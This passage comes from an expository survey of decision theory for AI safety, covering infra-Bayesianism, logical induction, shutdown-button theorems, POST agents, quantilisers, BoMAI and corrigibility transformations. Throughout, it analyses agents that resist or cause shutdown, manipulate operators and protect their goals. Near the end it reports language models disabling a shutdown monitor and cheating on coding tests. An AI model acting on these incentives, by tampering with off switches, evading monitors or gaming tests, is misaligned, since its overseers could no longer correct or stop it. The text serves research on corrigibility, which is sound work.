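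An infra-Bayesian agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has them. It may give each hypothesis $h_i$ a weight $w_i$ and value an action $x$ at $\sum_i w_i\,v_{h_i}(x)$, the weighted average of the action's worst-case values under each hypothesis. The sets represent Knightian uncertainty.

### Updating without abandoning a plan

Learning is harder with a set of distributions than with a single distribution. Suppose the agent will see a green or a red light. After green it chooses between $a$ and $b$, and after red it has no choice. Its credal set contains the following two distributions and their mixtures.

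| | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of green | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reward after red | 1 | 0 |
| Reward from $a$ after green | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected reward from $b$ after green | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Before the light appears, a plan to choose $b$ is worth 0.6 under the first distribution and 0.4 under the second, so its worst case is 0.4. A plan to choose $a$ is worth 0.7 and 0.2, with a worst case of 0.2, so the agent plans to choose $b$.

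The light turns green. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, the worst case for $b$ is now 0.2 and the worst case for $a$ is 0.4, so the agent abandons its plan even though it made the plan for this situation.

The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by remembering what the agent would have received after red. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain the rule in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Instead of a distribution, the agent stores a pair $(m,c)$. The first part, $m$, is a distribution multiplied by a scale factor, and the second part is a fixed offset. The pair assigns to a reward function $f$ the value $m(f)+c$, where $m(f)$ is the sum of the rewards weighted by $m$. When the agent observes the event $L$, it replaces the pair with

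$$\big(m\,\mathbf{1}_L,\ \ c+m(f\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{not }L})\big).$$

The first part keeps only the possibilities that fit the observation. The second adds the expected reward from the possibilities that the observation ruled out.

After green, the first distribution has an offset of 0.5 and the second an offset of 0. Choosing $b$ is worth $0.5\times0.2+0.5=0.6$ under the first and $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ under the second. Both values are the same as before the light appeared, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling makes a constant reward of 1 worth 1 again, without changing the ranking.

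If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every action and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. If it contains several, the agent acts as if it had committed to its plan in advance, much like the updateless agents in the work on tiling.

Aryal and colleagues also applied the method to Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts \$10 in a closed box only if it predicts the agent will leave an extra \$1 on the table. Their agent leaves the \$1 whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy. They gave the agent a complete description of the problem, so it had nothing to learn.

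### A controller that knows part of the law

Kosoy gives the example of a simplified city with three roads. Residents drive to the beach on one road or to the cinema on another, and a third road crosses both. Each day a controller sets the traffic lights, then sees how many people used each road. It assumes that the expected number of leisure trips and the expected number of trips on the crossing road both stay constant, but it makes no assumption about how residents choose between the beach and the cinema. Their choice could depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves.

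Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 300 crossing trips a day. Each set of lights repeats every 60 seconds, and each colour must last between 10 and 50 seconds. A driver whose light is red for $R$ seconds in every 60 stops with probability $R/60$ and then waits $R/2$ seconds on average, so the expected wait is $R^2/120$ seconds. When the leisure drivers' light is red for $R$ seconds, the crossing drivers' light is red for the other $60-R$ seconds.

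Let $R_B$ and $R_C$ be the red times for drivers to the beach and the cinema. In the worst case, all 600 leisure drivers choose the road with the longer red light, and the total wait in seconds is

$$5\max(R_B^2,R_C^2)+2.5(60-R_B)^2+2.5(60-R_C)^2 .$$

The lowest possible value is 9,000, which occurs when both red times are 30 seconds. The table compares this setting with the best one for a planner who is certain that everyone will go to the beach.

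| Setting | Total wait if everyone goes to the beach | Total wait if everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| $R_B=30$, $R_C=30$ | 9,000 seconds | 9,000 seconds |
| $R_B=20$, $R_C=50$ | 6,250 seconds | 16,750 seconds |

The controller starts without the figures of 600 and 300, but because these are stable, it learns them from the daily counts. It doesn't need to learn how the leisure trips divide, because it already allows for every division.

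### What the regret bound promises

This problem is a bandit, a repeated choice in which nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the agent has learned. The name comes from slot machines. Let $h^*$ be a true hypothesis, which means that the environment always stays within its credal sets, and let $V^*$ be the highest worst-case value available under $h^*$. The regret over $T$ rounds is

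$$R_T = T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

If the regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average reward eventually reaches at least $V^*$, whatever the environment does within those limits. In the city, the average wait falls to 9,000 seconds a day or less. This still requires a weaker form of realisability, because some hypothesis must be true, but a true statement about part of the world is much easier to find than a complete description.

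The comparison is also less demanding than the usual one. If everyone always goes to the beach, a wait of 6,250 seconds is possible, but the guarantee does not require the controller to achieve it. Appel and Kosoy partly address this by pointing out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret against all of them will do about as well as the most favourable true one allows. If the controller's hypotheses include "everyone goes to the beach" and it has low regret against that hypothesis too, it must eventually approach 6,250 seconds.

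### Regret results from 2024 to 2026

In all the main results, regret is of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Average regret per round therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so it is about a tenth as large after 100 times as many rounds.

| Result | Environments covered | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Bandits in which unknown linear equations restrict the average outcome of each action | First $\sqrt T$ bound for this class, even with infinitely many actions |
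| Appel and Kosoy | The same class, and robust Markov decision processes with finitely many states and fixed-length episodes | Better dependence on the number of unknown parameters, and $\sqrt T$ where the best earlier bound was $T^{2/3}$ |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear bandits whose actions and outcomes each fill a ball | An algorithm that runs in polynomial time |

In a robust Markov decision process, the current state and action determine a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and $A$ actions, Appel and Kosoy obtain a bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes. This is the closest of these results to ordinary reinforcement learning, but their algorithm is not efficient.

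Kosoy and Pathak's learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, which represents the combinations of action and average outcome it has learned are possible. It scores each action by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less. It repeats the action with the best score until the average outcome no longer fits the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so the learner spends most of its time on actions whose results it can already anticipate. Kosoy and Pathak proved a $T^{2/3}$ bound largely by themselves, and report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then improved it to $\sqrt T$.

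No learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ for this class by more than logarithmic factors, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit was already known. The class is narrow. It excludes the traffic lights, because their permitted settings form a box instead of a ball and the waiting time is not linear in the settings. Small extensions of the class are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

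These results no longer require the agent to have an exact hypothesis, but their proofs rely on the agent being able to recover from mistakes, so they don't cover traps. In a bandit, the same choices return every round, and in the robust decision processes, each episode starts afresh. The results therefore apply better to a robot that learns to clean a room over many attempts than to one that could burn the house down on its first attempt.

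Regret also depends on what the agent observes. Kosoy warns that regret is often poor when the agent sees only its reward and each hypothesis only sets a minimum for the expected reward. The traffic controller has an advantage because it sees how many people used each road as well as the total wait.

### When worst-case choice is too cautious

An agent that plans for the worst case can miss out on a lot of reward. Aryal and colleagues give an example with two slot machines. The first pays with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. An unknown mechanism resets the probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second machine because that machine's worst case is better, even if the first pays more often for a thousand rounds.

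They defend this on the grounds that an adversary could make the first arm attractive and then lower its payments as soon as the agent switches. That is a good reason if there may be an adversary, but if the payments depend on the weather, the agent is ignoring useful evidence. Designers could also give the agent the hypothesis that the probabilities stay fixed, but then they have to think of the regularity in advance.

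In a second experiment, Aryal and colleagues measured this disadvantage. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but does not estimate how likely the world is to be risky.

| Worlds | Bayesian's prior probability of a risky world | Bayesian's median regret | Infra-Bayesian's median regret |
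|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% risky | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The Bayesian figures are for an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Worst-case choice helped greatly when the prior was badly wrong, made no difference when the agent's prior expectation of danger was correct, and lost the agent almost all of its potential gain when the world was usually safe. The experiment does not test the case where every hypothesis is false, because even the badly mistaken Bayesian agent gave the true kind of world a weight of 1%. It also doesn't demonstrate the $\sqrt T$ guarantees, because the infra-Bayesian agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

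The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how wide the designers make its credal sets. If the sets are so wide that every action could lead to anything, all actions have the same worst case and the agent has no basis for choosing. If the sets are too narrow, the truth may lie outside them, and the agent is in the same position as the Bayesian with two false hypotheses. Designers face a similar choice with the Golden Handcuffs agent, which has a single prior, when they decide how bad a reward it should imagine.

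### Giving up knowledge of all logical consequences

A Bayesian agent also has to know everything that follows from what it knows. If a statement is a theorem, the rules of probability require the agent to give it a probability of 1, however long the proof is. AIXI can satisfy this kind of requirement only because it has unlimited computing power. A real reasoner might reasonably give a probability of 10% to the claim that some very distant digit of $\pi$ is a 7, although arithmetic already determines the digit. Ordinary probability theory does not allow a reasoner to hold such a belief, or to revise it just by thinking.

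Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a theory of these beliefs in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat a reasoner as a market that sets a price between \$0 and \$1 for every mathematical statement each day. A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true, so its price serves as its probability. A separate process proves more theorems over time.

A trader is a polynomial-time program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices. We calculate what a trader is worth under every assignment of truth values that is consistent with what the process has proved so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit it.

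Two simple traders show what the criterion demands:

- Suppose the market prices a statement at 70 cents and its negation at 50 cents. A trader sells one share of each for \$1.20 and will have to pay out exactly \$1, so it gains 20 cents without risk. If the market repeated this mistake for ever, the gains would be unlimited.
- Suppose a simple program can generate an endless list of theorems, and the market keeps pricing new ones at 60 cents. A trader buys one share, waits for the proof, collects its profit of 40 cents and buys another. It never risks more than 60 cents, but its profit has no limit.

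After some point, the market must therefore price such theorems near \$1 as soon as they appear on the list, even if their proofs will take much longer to find. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the distant digits of $\pi$, the price of each possible value for such a digit settles near 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the criterion. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one, with a limited budget for each, and searches for prices at which the combined trader cannot make a profit. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the criterion sets no limit on how long it takes for the prices to become good.

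Appel and Kosoy borrowed the idea of a market for their learner, which can run when there are finitely many hypotheses and outcomes. Each hypothesis becomes a bettor, and the learner sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would end up with more than the total wealth, which is impossible. With 1,000 hypotheses, the learner's total prediction error, on their measure, stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds it plays. An extra bettor bets that rewards will be lower than the learner predicts, which keeps the learner from being too optimistic.

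### Why good prices are not enough for good choices

Logical induction is a theory of belief and does not specify how to act. The obvious way to use it is to look up the price of a bet that each action leads to a high reward, conditional on the agent taking that action, and then choose the action with the highest price. But each bet is void if the agent doesn't take the action. Suppose $a$ gives a reward of 0.5 and $b$ would give 1, but the market values $b$ at only 0.2. The agent chooses $a$, every bet on $b$ is void, and a trader who knew the true value of $b$ earns nothing from it. The market can therefore undervalue $b$ indefinitely without being exploitable.

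Designers could make the agent occasionally try $b$ at random, so that some of the bets count. But random trials bring back the danger of traps. They also show only what happens when the agent takes $b$ at random, and a predictor might respond differently if the agent chose $b$ deliberately. The agent that took the \$5 note instead of the \$10 note made a similar mistake about the option it never took.

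### Safety proposals and their critics

Kosoy pursues this work as part of her learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that aims to understand agents well enough to prove that an AI system will pursue its users' goals. The agenda's main safety proposal is Physicalist Superimitation, formerly called PreDCA. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which the agent's hypotheses describe the universe and the computations that take place in it, and the agent has no special position. AIXI, by contrast, measures the simplicity of a theory by the length of a program that prints AIXI's own percepts. Simple laws of physics would become very complicated if they were written this way, as equations for the colours on one person's retina. Under Physicalist Superimitation, the AI would look for its user among the computations in the universe, infer the user's values from them and act on those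 values. The protocol is still hypothetical, and it depends on a way to infer values from imperfectly rational behaviour.

To handle uncertainty about logic, the agenda proposes metacognitive agents, which can run programs and observe their output. They therefore learn about computation the same way they learn about the world. Running a program seldom does lasting harm, so an agent can experiment freely with computations even if the outside world is full of traps, then use what it learns to plan its actions in the world more carefully. No program can compute all the truths about computations, so the agent's hypotheses about them cannot be complete. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses suit this because they can be partial. Kosoy thinks that logical induction may have a role here but that it leaves important questions unanswered.

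Wyeth doubts that safety researchers need logical induction to understand superintelligence. He thinks it matters more for building systems that improve themselves, and that an aligned superintelligence could work out how to improve itself safely. His argument is reasonable if the first superintelligence is already aligned. But until an aligned superintelligence exists, people have to decide whether to trust a system whose behaviour they cannot fully compute, even if they have its complete source code. They are uncertain about the logical consequences of something they already know, which is the kind of uncertainty logical induction describes. Wyeth has also asked for the case for infra-Bayesianism, though his doubts about it are less definite.

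## Dropping the assumptions of complete preferences and full maximisation

An infra-Bayesian agent has complete preferences, even though its beliefs can have gaps. It scores every action by its worst case and chooses the action with the highest score, just as AIXI and the expected-utility maximiser choose the action with the highest average. An agent with complete preferences also ranks being shut down against continuing to run. If it prefers one to the other, it has a reason to interfere with the people who decide whether to shut it down.

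In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) formalised this worry in three theorems. He wants agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He calls the project constructive decision theory because it concerns how we want artificial agents to behave, whether or not rational agents behave that way.

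### Three theorems about a shutdown button

The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Preventing lowers the probability of a press, causing raises it, and neither has any other effect. Let $U$ be the lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) that the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and $P$ the lottery it expects if somebody does. By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers $U$ to $P$ will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers $P$ to $U$ will reliably try to cause it, if six conditions hold:

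1. The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts its own next choice.
3. It does not care whether it tried to manipulate the button, only about everything else that happens.
4. If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it does not mind moving probability from one to the other.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it weakly prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, it weakly prefers $X$ to $Z$.
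6. It prefers one lottery to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first.

Completeness is not on this list. An agent that has no preference between $U$ and $P$ escapes the First Theorem, and the Second Theorem limits how often that can happen. It assumes the first and fifth conditions, plus completeness. If such an agent lacks a preference between $X$ and $Y$, then anything it prefers to $X$ it also prefers to $Y$. The proof is short:

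1. The agent lacks a preference between $X$ and $Y$. Because its preferences are complete, it must be exactly indifferent.
2. Let $X^+$ be any lottery that it prefers to $X$.
3. By transitivity, it prefers $X^+$ to $Y$.

The first step fails without completeness, because the agent might instead have a preferential gap, where it weakly prefers neither option to the other. Adding a small bonus to one option always makes an indifferent agent prefer that option, but may not do so when the agent has a preferential gap. For example, someone who cannot decide between a career in law and a career in music will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds a dollar to the salary.

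Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent that discovers facts. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and it may be short or long depending on when the agent shuts down. The agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in each trajectory, and it prefers more facts when trajectories are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. If the agent had no preference between one short trajectory and two long ones with different numbers of facts, the theorem implies that it would be indifferent between the two long ones. But it prefers the one with more facts, so it can lack a preference between each short trajectory and at most one long one, which makes at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 pairs it prefers one trajectory to the other, and will often have a reason to tamper with the button.

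Tampering usually uses up time or energy, which the First Theorem ignores. The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes accept this loss. We can write a trajectory as the number of facts discovered at each step. An agent that will give up one fact now for two later prefers $\langle 2,5\rangle$ to $\langle 3,3\rangle$, and $\langle 3,3\rangle$ to $\langle 4,1\rangle$. We can then compare $\langle 3,3\rangle$ with $\langle 3,\text{shutdown}\rangle$.

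- If it prefers $\langle 3,3\rangle$, it also prefers $\langle 2,5\rangle$ to $\langle 3,\text{shutdown}\rangle$. It will give up a fact at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second.
- If it prefers $\langle 3,\text{shutdown}\rangle$, it also prefers that to $\langle 4,1\rangle$. It will give up a fact to bring shutdown about.
- If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

Completeness guarantees that one of the three cases applies. The theorem shows that such trades exist, but not how often an agent would meet one. But more patient agents will sacrifice more, and designers usually want patient agents.

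An agent that never tampers must violate at least one condition, so the theorems provide a list of assumptions to relax. Most are poor candidates, which leaves completeness. An agent that cannot think one step ahead, or does not want better chances of what it prefers, is of little use. Designers could train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts they could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. Stuart Armstrong's proposal gives up the first condition by adding a correction to the utility function that keeps the agent exactly indifferent to the button. Carey points out that such an agent's options often tie, which leaves its choice undefined.

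Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the First Theorem gives less reason to worry than it seems to, because it describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog, for example, would like to eat something disgusting in the street, but drops it when told. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people's wishes has two reasons to obey. Thorstad adds that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He is right that the theorem doesn't show that an agent would cause such a catastrophe. His defence, though, requires an agent that cares about what people want and takes their requests as good evidence, as in the off-switch game, and people most need the shutdown button when designers have failed to build such an agent.

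### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent prefers five facts to four if it shuts down at the same time either way. It has a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, however many facts each contains.

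POST concerns trajectories, but an agent that is unsure when it will shut down has to choose between lotteries. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a property he calls Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. One rule of this kind gives each length $l$ a fixed weight $w_l$ and picks the action $a$ that maximises

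$$\sum_l w_l\,\mathbb{E}[\,u\mid a,\ \text{length}=l\,].$$

Consider an agent that can spend some of its time blocking access to its button, at the cost of one fact.

| Action | Chance of a press | Facts if someone presses | Facts if nobody presses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Prevent a press | 10% | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

An ordinary maximiser prevents the press because doing so raises its average by 1. The POST agent compares only outcomes of the same length, 5 with 4 and 10 with 9, so it leaves the button alone. With equal weights, its rule gives 7.5 for leaving the button alone and 6.5 for preventing the press. The same reasoning stops it from spending resources to cause a press. Thornley says in a comment that such agents won't spend resources to shift probability between lengths. If tampering used no resources, however, the actions would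 tie and the rule would not forbid tampering.

Thorstad's main complaint is about performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have these preferences, measure the usefulness of a policy $\pi$ by comparing the coins $C$ it collects with the most that any policy could collect in a game of the same length:

$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi)=\sum_l \Pr(L=l\mid\pi)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(C\mid L=l)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_l}(C\mid L=l)}.$$

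Here $L$ is the length of the game and $\pi^*_l$ is the best policy for length $l$. They also want the agent to choose each available length equally often. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. Suppose the agent can collect 1 coin in the short game and 10 in the long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 10. The neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 5.5, but both get the maximum usefulness score of 1.

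Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, since the long game could contain any number of coins. But the loss is limited as a share of the total. With two equally likely lengths, the neutral agent still gets more than half of what the ordinary agent gets. With a hundred equally likely lengths, the guarantee falls to a hundredth, which would matter a good deal for an agent that could run for years.

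A different problem, which Hudson (2026) raises in *Corrigibility Transformation*, is that a POST agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. For example, one plan might yield 5 facts in a short trajectory and 10 in a long one, while another yields 4 and 12. An agent that weights the two lengths equally prefers the second plan, which averages 8 facts to the first plan's 7.5. It still prefers the second plan when it is 99.9% sure that it is about to shut down, although the first would then yield about one more fact on average. The agent could therefore spend its last moments preparing for a future that its overseers have almost certainly ruled out.

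### Money pumps

The traditional argument for completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off. Suppose a POST agent is due to discover 5 facts in a short trajectory. A trader offers to swap this for 5 facts in a long trajectory, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between them. The trader then offers 4 facts in a short trajectory, and the agent may accept again for the same reason. If it does, it ends up with 4 facts in a short trajectory when it could have kept 5.

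An agent with complete preferences would refuse one of the trades. If it were indifferent at the first offer, it would have to prefer what it held at the second. Defenders of gaps in preferences can reply that the POST agent may accept both trades but doesn't have to. That offers little reassurance if the agent settles such choices by tossing a coin, since it then makes both trades a quarter of the time.

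A better reply is to have the agent remember the options it has turned down and never accept anything worse than one of them. Having given up 5 facts in a short trajectory, it refuses 4 in a short trajectory, and the pump stops. But this rule can bring back the behaviour the gaps were meant to prevent. Suppose the agent has made the first trade, and an overseer now intends to press the button, which would leave it with 4 facts in a short trajectory. The agent could give up a fact to prevent the press and get 4 facts in a long trajectory. Since the rule forbids the short trajectory, the agent gives up the fact to stay on.

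This case depends on an earlier offer of a guaranteed length. In practice, almost every action leaves some chance of shutdown at any time. Among such actions, the rule with fixed weights assigns every option a number, so the trader has no gaps to exploit at any one moment.

A subtler inconsistency remains, because the agent ignores evidence about how long it will last. In the earlier example, the first plan is worth 5 facts in a short trajectory and 10 in a long one, and the second is worth 4 and 12. Suppose a warning light comes on in 90% of short trajectories and 10% of long ones, and the agent must choose a plan only if the light comes on. Beforehand, with equal weights, that choice contributes $0.45\times5+0.05\times10=2.75$ under the first plan and $0.45\times4+0.05\times12=2.4$ under the second, so the agent intends to follow the first. When the light comes on, it applies its equal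 weights afresh and switches to the second. It might therefore give something up beforehand to commit itself to the first plan.

Thornley is choosing which agents to build, so vulnerability to money pumps is a drawback for him to weigh. A designer may accept an agent that sometimes loses out in a series of trades if it leaves its shutdown button alone. It would be more worrying if training penalised these losses, because the agent might then learn to fill the gaps in its preferences with ordinary ones.

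### Settling for the top tenth

Jessica Taylor's 2016 quantiliser ranks every option but does not always choose the best. Designers supply a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation and their probabilities. The quantiliser keeps the top fraction $q$ of this distribution, ranked by expected utility, and picks from it at random in proportion to the original probabilities. With $q=1$ it imitates the person. As $q$ shrinks, it approaches a maximiser limited to actions the person might take.

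Let $b(a)$ be the base probability of an action and $Q(a)$ the quantiliser's probability. Discarding the rest of the distribution multiplies the surviving probabilities by $1/q$, so $Q(a)\le b(a)/q$ for every action. Multiplying by any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, and adding up over actions, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_b[c].$$

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, 10 of which are disasters that the utility function does not penalise. The person picks a disaster 0.1% of the time. In the worst case, all ten disasters score in the top 1,000 plans, and a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ picks a disaster 1% of the time. If a disaster scores highest of all, a maximiser picks it every time.

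The bound holds for every cost function, so designers don't need to know which plans would be disastrous. No rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. This guarantee requires that no action have more than $1/q$ times its base probability, and the quantiliser puts as much probability on the best actions as this limit allows.

The base distribution plays the role that the mentor played for agents that are cautious about traps, and it must be just as trustworthy. The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices, since a 1% risk on each of 100 independent choices gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Designers could apply the rule once to a complete plan for all 100 choices, but they would then need to know how a person would distribute probability over such plans. The quantiliser also still has an incentive to resist shutdown. If a person in its position would disable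 the off switch once in 10,000 cases, the quantiliser would do so at most once in 1,000.

### An agent that cares only about the current episode

AIXI plans over its entire future. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) relaxes this part of full maximisation with an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and types in replies and rewards. It acts in episodes, and in each one it maximises only the reward for that episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps give a reward of 0.

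The agent cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then its rewards for the episode are fixed, and it does not care about later episodes, so it would gain nothing by taking over the world. In terms of the Third Theorem, it is patient only within an episode.

But the agent has to learn that this is its situation, and it faces the same ambiguity as in the earlier example of the camera and the card. Its reward might be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the agent's observations. If the agent believes the second, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside that later rewrites the memory.

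Cohen and colleagues address this through the prior. Each hypothesis is a program with unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ cells during one, and its weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A program that makes the current reward depend on outside events has to simulate them during the episode. A program that makes it depend only on the room doesn't have to simulate the rest of the world until the door opens. If simulating the outside events takes ten extra cells, the hypothesis's weight falls by a factor of about a thousand when $\beta=0.5$, and by ten billion when $\beta=0.1$. The agent acts only on its most probable hypothesis, so a hypothesis that ties reward to outside events does no harm once another is more probable.

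A hypothesis is benign if, according to it, the current reward never depends on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The safety proof relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true hypothesis. The theorem states that, under this assumption, the probability that the agent's chosen hypothesis is benign in every episode after some point approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

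The restriction to accurate hypotheses matters because a crude model of the whole world might need less memory than an accurate model of one room. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This gives some support to the general idea but is far from the exact claim in the proof. The theorem also leaves open how many episodes pass before the agent becomes safe.

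The agent is also meant to be useful. Like Mentee, it explores by deferring to a human mentor, though for a whole episode at a time, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. This result requires realisability for both the mentor's policy and the environment. The old incentives remain on a small scale inside the room. The agent gains reward from answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It also loses reward if the operator leaves early, so it has an incentive to keep the door shut until the episode's time limit.

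### Ranked objectives

To get corrigibility, other researchers keep the agent's ranking of outcomes complete but change what it ranks highest. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) falls between the two approaches. Under non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. In the paper's version of the off-switch game, the human sends a shutdown instruction along with her preferences, and the robot's preferences about shutdown must be independent of its preferences about tasks.

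Aran Nayebi obtains a similar priority with ordinary numbers in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. His agent has five objectives. In order of importance, it waits for human approval, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and does its task. It maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\dots>\alpha_5$. If the task's utility lies between $-B$ and $B$, the most important condition on the weights is

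$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5 .$$

With $B=1$, the weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy this. Waiting scores $+1$ on the first objective and acting without approval scores $-1$, so acting loses 20 weighted points. Acting could gain at most $12+5+2=19$ on truth, low impact and the task. Waiting does not damage the switch, so the agent waits.

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth, has minimal impact and then does the task as well as it can. Corrigibility alone does not make the agent beneficial, because a person could approve harmful actions. To show when the agent is beneficial, he relies on a result from *Human Control* (2023) by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, which says that people are no worse off on average if the agent obeys, the overseer stops it whenever stopping looks better, and immediate shutdown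 is harmless.

His theorem for many rounds, which also covers copies that the agent creates, is weaker than it seems. It requires three safety margins to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum $\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$. One of these margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the sum is more than $4\alpha_4$. The requirement can therefore hold only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/9, so the agent must be nearly as short-sighted as BoMAI is between episodes. The guarantee of net benefit in this setting also requires the task's utility to be at its maximum in every round, and then allows no error.

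Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the agent. No program can decide, for every altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave, because such a program could also solve the halting problem. A randomised check can efficiently test for misbehaviour over a fixed number of steps.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson observes that an agent resists updates to its goal because they would stop it from achieving that goal. He lets the agent refuse an update without penalty, so it has no reason to give anything up to avoid one by other means. He then changes the reward so that the agent gains nothing by refusing.

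In a hypothetical example, an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a target. The direct route crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. The agent can first press a button that disables the tile, but the detour reduces its reward by 1. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse requests.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
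|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The original agent refuses. If designers simply ban refusal, it takes the detour. Under Hudson's transformation, the reward for an action is the value that the original goal would assign to it if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus $\delta$ (here 0.1) for accepting:

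$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[i=1].$$

The subscript $i$ is 1 for accepting and 0 for refusing, and $Q_G$ is the expected future reward under the original goal $G$. The agent receives the whole reward as soon as it selects an action and ignores later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal. Its best action is now to take the direct route and accept.

The theorem covers any original goal that places no value on the agent's goal for its own sake, and it assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has. Under these conditions, the new goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until the first request arrives. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard when updates have no effect. This performance result is stronger than POST's, but the agent must have good estimates of $Q_G$, and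 it would be indifferent between blocking requests and leaving them alone if blocking had no downside. For agents that build other agents, designers must also list the actions that create incorrigible ones.

Hudson tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. He gave them coding tests that they could pass only by cheating and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time under the ordinary goal and 1.0% under the transformed one. They still cheated about 92% of the time under the transformed goal, so it made them more willing to be stopped but no more honest about the task.

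### An agent that wants to shut down

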